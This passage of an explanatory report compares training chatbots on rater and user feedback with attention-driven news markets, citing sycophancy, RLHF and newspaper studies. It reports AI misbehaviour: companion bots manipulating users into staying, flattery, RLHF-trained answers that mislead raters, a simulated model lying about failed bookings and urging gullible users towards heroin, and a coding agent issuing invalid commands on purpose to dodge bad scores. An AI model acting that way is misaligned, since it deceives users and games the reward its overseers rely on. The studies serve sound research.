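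*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, an informal post from the same month, offers another explanation, which is that the teasers probably come from the system prompt. This is text that a developer places before every conversation to steer the model, usually out of the user's sight. In the post's first test, several GPT-5 models without a system prompt answered "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of their 450 answers contained a teaser, and neither did any of the 864 answers that eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave to a broader set of questions.

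On the website, the teasers seemed to have appeared in several models at once. The author could still produce them on 16 March but not on the 17th, and TechRadar reported that OpenAI was taking steps to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". A sudden start and stop across several models fits an edited system prompt better than retraining, though the author calls this timeline speculative and allows that training may have made the teasers easy to trigger. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini still offered further help in 71% of its answers, compared with 6% for Gemini 3 Flash. These offers are not teasers, but a short instruction might be enough to turn them into teasers.

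If the prompt caused the teasers, they are poor evidence that approval-seeking training produces clickbait on its own. They would instead show that a developer can undo, at the last step, what the raters encouraged.

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports on a working paper, co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, about how these apps respond when users say goodbye. In more than 37% of the conversations studied, the chatbot used at least one manipulative tactic to keep the user there. Some users then engaged up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. A rater asked whether such a reply respected the user's wish to leave would presumably have marked it down, while a metric based on the number of messages would have counted it as a success.

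### When the rater likes the wrong answer

Reading a response to the end helps a rater notice when it doesn't answer the question, but it is less help in spotting a complete, pleasant answer that is wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined human comparisons that Anthropic had published. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that went along with a user's mistake over a correct one.

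The raters behind those comparisons had unusually loose instructions. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" meant, and they judged replies in their own conversations, so the model could flatter their opinions. Lambert mentions a question, prompted by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether someone other than the person who asked the question should choose between the answers. That would remove the personal flattery, but it is hard to arrange in long conversations, where someone has to pick an answer before the conversation can continue.

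More detailed instructions to raters might also help, but Lambert doubts that they can solve the problem, because sycophancy reflects tendencies that a developer may not think to mention. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed by Goldman (2025) for *Fortune*, said that telling a model not to be sycophantic may teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy. Raters could unintentionally teach the same lesson by marking down the compliments they recognise as flattery, since the model would not be penalised for flattery they mistake for sincere praise.

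Sycophancy persists in current chatbots, at least by their developers' own measures. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, which used an automatic classifier to check conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, using criteria such as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Raters would also struggle to establish the right answer on those two subjects. We can't tell from these figures how much of the sycophancy comes from raters, though, because Anthropic trains Claude in several ways.

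*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy. One common test is to ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and count how often the model abandons it. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceive the resulting behaviour as sycophantic. This matters for rating because raters can penalise sycophancy only if they recognise it.

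Raters can miss outright errors in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program. The researchers knew the right answers and compared the model's output before and after training on human approval. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about texts and by 18 points for programs.

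These raters had read the answers and had been told plainly to judge whether each was correct. However, they lacked time. Reading a program takes a minute or two, but finding the case in which it fails can take an afternoon. A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by running tests on the program, so the result matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check easily.

Training may do worse than the attention market on factual accuracy. The freelancers in Serra-Garcia's study made no more factual errors when they wrote for attention than when they wrote to inform. But they handed in their work before seeing any reactions, whereas training adjusts a policy in response to the score of each answer, so the policy can drift towards errors that people miss.

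### Attention is scarce for raters too

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers a mathematical account of how such oversights reach the reward model. Xing takes the Bradley-Terry formula and replaces the difference between the two scores with

ℓ = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is how much better the first answer would look to a rater who had studied everything relevant. The multiplier β represents attention and falls towards zero when the difference is hard to see. The term η covers anything that biases the choice regardless of merit, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. The sigmoid function turns ℓ into a probability as before.

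Suppose a careful judge would put the informative insomnia summary two points ahead. With full attention (β = 1) and no tilt, it wins 88% of the time. If a hurried rater has a tenth of that attention (β = 0.1), ℓ falls to 0.2 and the summary wins only 55% of the time. Two summaries that differ by just 0.2 points would produce the same 55% under full attention. Xing calls the hurried comparison "hard because hidden" and the other "hard because close". A standard reward model treats both as small differences, even though the hidden one is large. If the other summary's easier style also tilts the hurried rater's choice by half a point, ℓ becomes −0.3 and the better summary wins only 43% of the time.

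Making up for low attention by buying more comparisons is expensive, because the information in each one falls with the square of attention. A tenth of the attention leaves about a hundredth of the information. In the example without a tilt, Xing's lower bound implies that a developer would need at least 82 comparisons to pick the better summary with no more than a 5% risk of error, compared with at least two at full attention. If there is a tilt of unknown size, no number of comparisons can separate it from merit, because the data contain only the sum of the two.

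Uneven attention can make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when most raters choose correctly in every comparison. Xing imagines three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0 points. People pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Each majority is right, yet the fitted reward model puts B first. B's advantage over C is easy to see, and that lopsided win raises B's score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. A's larger advantage over C is harder to notice, so A wins both its comparisons narrowly and ends up with a lower score than B.

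Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. If each model had a single underlying score, A's lead over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Chance alone would make about 2.5% of the variation in these leads inconsistent with that rule. The actual figure was 4.2%, which would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

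The misfit is real but small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Limited attention is only one possible cause. Another could be that the votes combine many people and many kinds of question, since one model may be better at code while another is better at poetry. Chatbot Arena's visitors are also unpaid and don't get the detailed instructions a rater gets.

In Xing's other data, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. People also took longer over close calls, averaging 2.2 seconds for a tie and 1.4 seconds for the widest gap. Their response times gave some indication of how large the difference was, but their choices gave almost none. Rating software typically records how long each decision takes, so Xing suggests releasing those times along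 with the choices. They may not be as informative for long written answers, where a slow rater may simply be reading.

In an attention market, limited attention determines which texts people open. A rater is paid to read both texts in a comparison, so limited attention instead determines which differences the rater notices, and therefore which ones influence the reward model. A developer can help raters notice more by giving them more time, supplying the source material or hiring people who know the subject. A publisher has no equivalent way to inform a click, because readers have to choose before they can study the text.

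### What the rater is asked to reward

All of this assumes that the developer wants informative answers, which paid rating doesn't guarantee. In a further test, Serra-Garcia had people read summaries written to inform alongside summaries written for sharing, then pick the one they thought others would share most. They picked those written for sharing significantly more often. Like raters, these people had read the finished texts, but they were asked to judge popularity. A developer can ask raters that kind of question too, as Meta did when it had them rank answers by how engaging they were.

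Rating after reading removes the incentive to raise a question and withhold the answer, provided that raters are told to reward informative answers and no reward for further messages restores the incentive. That incentive was one explanation for the freelancers' thin summaries. The other was that they cut details of samples and methods because such details are dull, and rating does much less to prevent that. A rater in a hurry may not notice that a dull detail is missing, and may prefer the shorter, friendlier text.

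## What happens when developers train on users' live reactions?

Raters cost money, and they usually judge answers meant for someone else. A popular chatbot has millions of users who react to its answers for free. They tap a thumb or heart icon, write another message or close the window. These reactions are live user signals, and a developer can fit a reward model to them much as it would to raters' choices.

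*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for training on users' live reactions. It argues that users' goals and values often differ from those of expert raters, so a model trained only on raters' choices may not suit the people it serves. But a heart tapped in passing has some of the same weaknesses as a click. Nobody has told the user to put truth before charm, and the user may not have checked the answer. Training on such reactions brings those weaknesses back into training, to a degree that depends on which reactions the developer counts and how much weight they get. Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have each published accounts of trying to train on live reactions.

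### A reward for clicks

Meta has trained a language model on clicks to write Facebook adverts. An advertiser types a text, and Meta's tool suggests other versions that the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained. Advertisers had long tested different texts for the same advert while keeping the picture and target audience unchanged. Meta took pairs of these texts, counted the one with the higher click rate as the winner, and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the results. It then trained the language model against this reward model with a KL penalty and, because the texts otherwise grew too long, a length penalty.

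For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave about 35,000 American advertisers either its click-trained model or an earlier one trained only to imitate selected adverts. Advertisers with the click-trained model got a 6.7% higher click rate, enough to turn 30 clicks per thousand views into 32.

Serra-Garcia's freelancers had a similar incentive but never saw the results. Meta's reward model learned from texts that had each been shown to thousands of people, so training could favour what readers responded to, which most human writers have to guess. It is less clear whether readers lost anything. The test counted clicks, which Meta uses as a stand-in for purchases because purchases are too rare to train on. More clicks don't show whether the adverts became vaguer or less accurate. An advertiser also chose the final text, as an editor would, and had some reason to reject one that misdescribed the product.

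### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues worked on Meta AI, a general chatbot whose users can press and hold a response to give it a heart. Only about one response in a thousand gets one. Meta preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were linked slightly more closely to whether new users were still active in their second week.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart. They then trained three versions of the same language model. They rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), using reward models trained on raters' comparisons, and varied only the weight on hearts.

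| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Real users gave the hearts during an A/B test, in which a company randomly shows each user one of two versions. The helpfulness score came from the reward model used in place of raters. Safety scores fell too, partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one.

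When heart reactions were added to the reward, the model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though its responses stayed about the same length. It also began saying goodbye, even in a conversation where the user typed gibberish and the version with the highest weight on hearts replied with farewells and good wishes turn after turn. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the policy learned to produce farewells whether or not the user was leaving.

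A reward for further messages would encourage teasers that keep the user talking. When the reward was for hearts instead, both trained versions ended with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. The effect of training on live signals therefore depends on what users are doing when they react, and it won't make every chatbot clingy.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave, and training on it did increase hearts. A more accurate reward model would not have solved the problem, because hearts are a poor measure of help. Han and colleagues consider the lighter weight on hearts a healthy balance. The evidence that helpfulness fell is a reward model's helpfulness score rather than new human ratings, but that score fell further when hearts counted for more, as one would expect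 if the heart reward was the cause.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

In March 2026 Meta published a much longer account, about characters that users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create and chat with. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, all built on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 with the stated goal of engagement. Meta developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight afterwards.

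Each cycle began with people's conversations with the current version. Raters read the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, and chose the more engaging response. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor responses. A reward model trained on their choices supplied the main reward for training the next version. Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test of that version against the one already in use.

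The raters therefore read before they judged, as raters normally do, but Meta asked them to judge something close to what an attention market rewards. Live reactions had a smaller role. Meta fitted separate models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or send written feedback. It ended up using only the predictions for another message and a thumbs-up, and only to help choose training examples. A model would write several responses to a real user's message, and the highest-scoring one could become an example for the next version to imitate.

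Nie and colleagues concluded that four biases made user signals unfit for direct training. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so a reward model trained on these ratings scores wordy answers above useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which rewards flattery. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so the reward model can predict a rating from the type of conversation without assessing the response. The reward model also gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

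Comparing two responses to the same message largely avoids the last two problems. A romantic conversation or a user's good mood affects both responses' scores equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The pairs of Facebook adverts had this kind of control because the picture and the audience stayed the same, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response does not. A developer can therefore remove some of the faults of live signals by arranging better comparisons, without hiring raters.

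### Version 12

Nie and colleagues measure engagement in two ways. Breadth is roughly the share of days in the test on which the average user engaged at all. Depth is how much users engaged when they did, for example how many messages they sent. The win rates in the table show how often the reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's, first on conversations with the public and then on internal ones with staff and contractors.

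| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

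Meta reports that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. Seven did raise the depth of engagement, although the gains from versions 8 and 9 could be due to chance. The changes in breadth for versions 8, 12 and 15 are too small to distinguish from zero.

Some of the growth came from pictures rather than text. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and these alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. Version 10 could add a picture without a request, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of its gain.

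Version 12 was the clear failure. On conversations with the public, it beat version 11 on the reward model's scores by more than any earlier version had beaten its predecessor. But on internal conversations it scored lower than version 11, and real users engaged less deeply with it. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into responses that the reward model could not score reliably, a case of over-optimisation. They cite this failure as another reason not to train directly on user signals, but they don't say that version 12 was trained that way. Its main reward, like that of the other versions, came from raters.

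Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%. Nie and colleagues report that versions 13 to 15 stayed within that limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% with the public and was among the most successful. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit. The gap looks like the better warning, although a single failure is weak evidence for a rule.

The A/B test checked the finished version with a separate audience, which a round of training lacks. Real users answered its messages for a week, and their behaviour contradicted the reward model's score. Meta also refitted its reward models as conversations changed. One fitted to comparisons up to September 2024 picked the response raters preferred in live chats from the next three months only 50% or 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

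Some unwanted behaviors had causes other than the reward. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji before the reward model scored a response, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Nie and colleagues explain that language models copy the style of earlier turns, so a developer has to clean up the conversations it trains on as well as the reward.

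### What happened to quality

Meta's goal was engagement, but it also measured instruction-following and needless refusals. In chats where people mildly provoked a character, the share of responses that broke its creator's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Raters had been marking and rewriting such responses, and the drop shows that rewarding engagement doesn't have to make a model less obedient. Most of the drop came before the model had live traffic, since version 7 was already at 7.5%. After the launch, needless refusals to the public fell from 48.8% of responses in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15.

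Version 7 scored lower on standard tests than the Llama model it started from. It solved 50.5% of the problems in MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions, compared with 68.0% for Llama, and scored 66.6% on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, compared with 86.0%. Live traffic cannot explain these drops, because version 7 predates the public launch. Turning a general model into a social one may have reduced its skill whatever the reward was. Version 2 had scored only 35.4% on MATH, which means much of the loss came early and later versions recovered part of it.

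Public traffic came in after that. By version 14, MATH had risen to 58.7% and MBPP had fallen to 55.8%. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 79.5% to 84.5%. These scores don't show a general decline, but they are weak evidence of how the characters behaved in conversation, because a model can pass a knowledge test and still tell a lonely user whatever they want to hear. Meta's published measures don't show how often the characters' claims were true or their advice sound.

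### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience was worse, and far more people saw it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

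OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

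OpenAI's account resembles Meta's experiment with hearts, where the reward model's helpfulness score fell as another reward took up more of the training, but it is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The company has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the sycophancy they caused.

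Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual tests. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the evaluation and A/B test results.

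An A/B test of this kind could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model trained partly on those ratings should do well on a test that counts them. Meta's test caught version 12 because its reward model had wrongly predicted what users would respond to. OpenAI's users apparently did respond well, at least at first, so more data of the same kind would only have confirmed it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

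OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let poor model behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

GPT-4o may have been trained on other live signals besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article of the same name, which reported that ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. According to people involved, early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, which suggests that users were rewarding something other than better reasoning.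 The article also mentions that a memo from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed user signals. This was apparently the "code red" alert that Fortune (2025) dates to early December 2025.

These users had read both answers before choosing, as paid raters do, but nobody had asked them to put accuracy before charm.

Users can also reasonably want charm. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took some users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth. These settings let users ask for warmth directly, so the developer has less need to infer that preference from their reactions, which risks rewarding agreement as well.

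### Two users in a hundred

Averages over all users can hide serious harm to a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because an experiment on real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical. One language model played the users and judged the responses of a small Llama model that had already had safety training. The researchers trained the Llama model towards the conversations with the best reactions and away from those with the worst, then repeated the process with the updated model.

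Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a table or a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users reacted badly when told about an error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted to do something dangerous, such as returning to heroin, and approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

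Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward harmful responses, so the result shows the effect of training on such approval, not how common such approval is. They therefore made a version of the second setting in which only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement. The model could see notes about each user from earlier conversations, which described some users as gullible and others as independent. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the gullible users and sensible advice to the rest. When two users were both losing their temper at work and at home, the model urged one to look for the causes of the anger and told the other that his staff and family were to blame.

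Even such a small group can affect training, as an example with invented approval rates shows. Suppose 90% of gullible users and 20% of other users approve of harmful encouragement, while 40% of gullible users and 80% of others approve of honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice gets an average approval of 79.2%, and giving everyone encouragement gets 21.4%. Encouraging the gullible 2% and being honest with the rest gets 80.2%, so training on approval alone will push the model towards treating the two groups differently if it can tell them apart.

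Training on users' live reactions could produce something worse than clickbait in one respect, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. A newspaper article is the same for every reader. A platform's ranking program can show different articles to different people, but only articles that someone has already written.

Ordinary raters offer some protection because the policy usually has no information about the rater who will judge its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Williams and colleagues note that raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they may reveal what they like to hear.

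The obvious safeguards only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the booking. When one user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival, it suggested so many subtitles might be tiring. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change in the harmful models, and none in the model that targeted 2% of users.

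The simulation is in some ways easier for the policy than real use, because it explicitly labels gullible users. In further trials with subtler clues, the model had slightly more trouble. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves or others came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. The training may have contributed, but those platforms offer companionship, so they may also attract more vulnerable people.

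### Low quality, or only a risk of it?

None of these studies tested what people had learned, as Serra-Garcia did. The closest measure is the helpfulness score of Meta's heart-trained models, which fell in versions that real users were talking to. OpenAI also released a model that was worse by its own judgment, though it gave no figure for the decline. The companies describe damage to tone, judgment and honesty with the user, but neither shows that its models got more facts wrong. The targeted harm in the simulation is still a risk, and a company can raise engagement for months without a clear loss on the measures it publishes, as Meta did with its characters.

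Training on live reactions has also coincided with better results, by one company's own measurements. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, which changes a programmer's files on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a method that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, trains on them, checks the result against its own tests and can release an improved version every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's changes stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages.

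These gains are small, but they don't seem to come from flattery. Programmers run the code and remove it if it fails, however friendly the agent was. They therefore react after seeing some of the consequences, whereas users who give a heart react before seeing them. Cursor currently gets its feedback within about an hour, so it can still miss faults that take longer to appear.

Composer still found loopholes. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask a clarifying question when a change was risky, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Meta's reward models had learned from thumbs ratings to undervalue such questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many. In both cases the developer had to notice the pattern and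 decide how many questions were enough, since users' reactions could not determine that.

Cursor counted the invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users need working code, and that each attempt serves as a bug report. But someone has to be checking for problems. Cursor's staff were monitoring how often the agent made edits, and they found that it was asking too many questions when that number started to fall.

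## Does it matter whether single items or the whole product is rewarded?

A programmer who deletes a faulty edit within the hour gives Cursor feedback on that edit, while one who cancels a subscription after months of slightly careless edits is reacting to all of them rather than to any single one. Newspapers also receive both kinds of signal. A click is a per-item reward for one article, while a subscription is an aggregate reward for everything the newspaper publishes.

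Aggregation can be across people as well as items. A reward model fitted to many raters combines their tastes into one score, whereas a newspaper can choose which readers to please. Aggregating across people has different effects from aggregating across items, and each leads to a different comparison with attention markets.

### Pay per article and pay per click

From September 2017 to January 2018, a Kenyan news site tested the effects of tying the pay for each article to the clicks it received (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025, *Incentivizing Engagement*). The site aimed to supply good local news but relied on advertising for income. Its freelancers chose their own topics and earned 100 Kenyan shillings, then about 96 US cents, for each article that passed a basic editorial check.

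In the trial, the site randomly assigned 217 writers to three groups. Seventy-two kept the flat fee, 74 moved to pay per click, and 71 could choose between the two. Under pay per click, an article earned nothing if it had fewer than 400 views, 100 shillings (the same as the flat fee) if it had 800, and about 150 if it had 5,000. The site had set these rates so that both contracts would pay the same on average, based on past traffic. Editors did not know which contract a writer had.

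| | Flat fee, average | Change under pay per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 |
| Pay per article, in shillings | 100 | +54 |
| Pay per writer per day, in shillings | 62 | −30 |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 points |
| Share of articles about national stories | 38% | +19 points |
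| Editors' quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.69 | no reliable change |

Writers paid per click published far less, but their articles drew many more readers. Balbuzanov and colleagues say that views per article tripled, although the estimate in their table is closer to fourfold. *Media and motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2019), an earlier draft, reported a rise of 180%, or just under threefold. The site gained more views to sell to advertisers and paid its writers less, so its profits rose.

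The writers also reported spending about eight more minutes on each article, an increase of a quarter. Editors, whom the site had told to judge accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, saw no improvement. The extra time probably went into attracting readers. Headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, but no more negative ones. The articles also became more negative and slightly more toxic, though toxicity was very low to begin with and its rise did not hold under the stricter statistical checks. The shift towards political and national stories held under every check.

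The timing may have exaggerated that move. Kenya held a disputed presidential election in August 2017 and a rerun in October, so political stories drew more clicks than usual. Editors also rejected articles that duplicated earlier ones, so if pay-per-click writers rushed to submit political stories, they may have pushed flat-fee writers towards other subjects and widened the gap between the groups.

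Both contracts paid per item, so the trial doesn't compare a per-item reward with an aggregate one. It does show how pay per click can work against variety in a site's coverage. Under the flat fee, a story about a village water pump paid as much as one about the presidential rerun. Pay per click made the local story less profitable to write, and neither contract paid anyone to keep the site's coverage varied. Nobody measured whether readers learned less or stopped visiting, and traffic was falling after the election anyway.

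The writers' two largest reactions were to change subjects and to write less. A policy in training can't do either, because the user chooses the subject and the policy has to answer. The drop in output also depended on the writers' fear of earning nothing. Among those who answered a survey about risk, the cautious writers cut their output sharply and the bold ones hardly did. Training usually pushes up the average score, and a policy has no income to protect. But a policy can still change its tone and emphasis in any answer, as the writers did.

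Variety can suffer in training too. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot to name their cat, and the reward model scores "Luna" highest. The policy gets the highest reward by suggesting Luna every time, because the reward model scores each answer separately. The KL penalty slows this narrowing, since the frozen copy would have suggested a wider range of names, but the score itself doesn't reward variety.

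### Revenue from visits and revenue from subscriptions

Subscribers pay for a newspaper as a whole, which seems to be the kind of reward the Kenyan writers lacked. The newspaper therefore has a reason to offer things that few people click on but subscribers value.

In *What do news readers want?*, Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026) tested this with four years of records from a large American city's daily newspaper, covering 605 million article visits. Visitors without a subscription could read two to four articles free within 30 or 60 days. A paywall then blocked the next article until they subscribed. The newspaper never displayed the count, so among people with similar reading habits, chance largely determined which article the paywall blocked. Martin and colleagues compared how often people subscribed with and without a paywall in the way to estimate how much readers would pay for different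 kinds of article.

The articles that drew visits were often not the ones that sold subscriptions. People visited all parts of the site, but they tended to subscribe when the paywall blocked articles on subjects such as public health, the economy and local politics. They were willing to pay about twice as much for the average article by a local news writer as for one by an entertainment writer. In a model built on these estimates, a newspaper maximizing subscription revenue moves staff from entertainment to local news and business, while one maximizing traffic does the reverse.

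Martin and colleagues also modelled a newspaper that sells articles one at a time. Single sales reward individual items, but they shifted staff in much the same way as subscriptions did. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from counting payments instead of visits, not from rewarding the whole product. Subscriptions still bring in more money, because potential subscribers to a regional newspaper value having access to everything.

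Real newspapers haven't clearly followed the model. A *PNAS Nexus* study led by Paramveer Dhillon found that newspapers cut local coverage by an average of 5.1% after adopting paywalls, according to the University of Michigan. The researchers took this as a move towards content with wider appeal. The model shows what would pay best at one newspaper, whereas Dhillon's team looked at what many newspapers did. Costs may also explain part of the difference. At the newspaper Martin and colleagues studied, even the sections that earned the most from digital subscriptions didn't earn enough to cover their writers' salaries, so an owner short of money might cut those sections anyway.

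Chatbot developers sell subscriptions too, which gives them a reason to care whether a user is still satisfied next year. That affects their decisions, but training still needs a score for each answer. In Meta's work on social characters, for example, Nie and colleagues could not calculate how a small change to the model's parameters would affect engagement across all the users in a test, so they trained on proxies that score one response at a time.

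### Losing one reader in a hundred

An invented example shows what a per-item reward can miss. Two sites each start with 1,000 daily readers and gain no new ones. One uses plain headlines, which 20% of its readers click each day, and loses nobody. The other uses teasing headlines, which 25% click, but 1% of its remaining readers stop visiting each day.

The plain site gets 200 clicks a day. The teasing site gets 250 on the first day, 247.5 on the second, and so on, so its total after n days is

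250 × (1 − 0.99^n) / 0.01.

| Days | Total clicks, plain | Total clicks, teasing | Readers left, teasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,698 | 932 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 6,507 | 740 |
| 47 | 9,400 | 9,412 | 624 |
| 90 | 18,000 | 14,882 | 405 |
| 365 | 73,000 | 24,362 | 26 |

The teasing headlines would be ahead by 21% in a seven-day test, the length Meta used for its characters, and still ahead by 8% in a month-long test. The totals are equal after about 47 days, and the teasing site then falls further behind every day.

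A company could notice the problem sooner by tracking daily clicks or the number of readers instead of total clicks. The teasing site's daily clicks drop below 200 on day 24, and 68 readers are missing after one week. But smaller losses are much harder to detect. If teasing drove away only 0.1% of readers a day, a week's test would show about seven missing out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The plain site would still overtake the teasing site after about 15 months.

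A reward model fitted to the clicks would never reflect the loss of readers, however long the developer collected data. Each record contains a headline, a reader who saw it, and whether that reader clicked, so people who have left the site produce no records. On day 90, the teasing site has fewer than half its original readers, but 25% of those who remain still click, so the reward model still scores teasing headlines higher. The gap in scores might even grow, since the readers who stay are probably those who mind teasing least.

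The developer could correct the reward by hand if it knew how often teasing headlines drive readers away. One day of teasing brings in 50 extra clicks but drives away ten readers, who would otherwise have made two clicks a day in total. Those lost clicks cancel the gain after 25 days. A developer that cared about the next 90 days would deduct 0.18 clicks from the reward each time a reader saw a teasing headline (a 1% chance of losing the reader × 0.2 clicks a day × 90 days), well above the 0.05 clicks gained from teasing.

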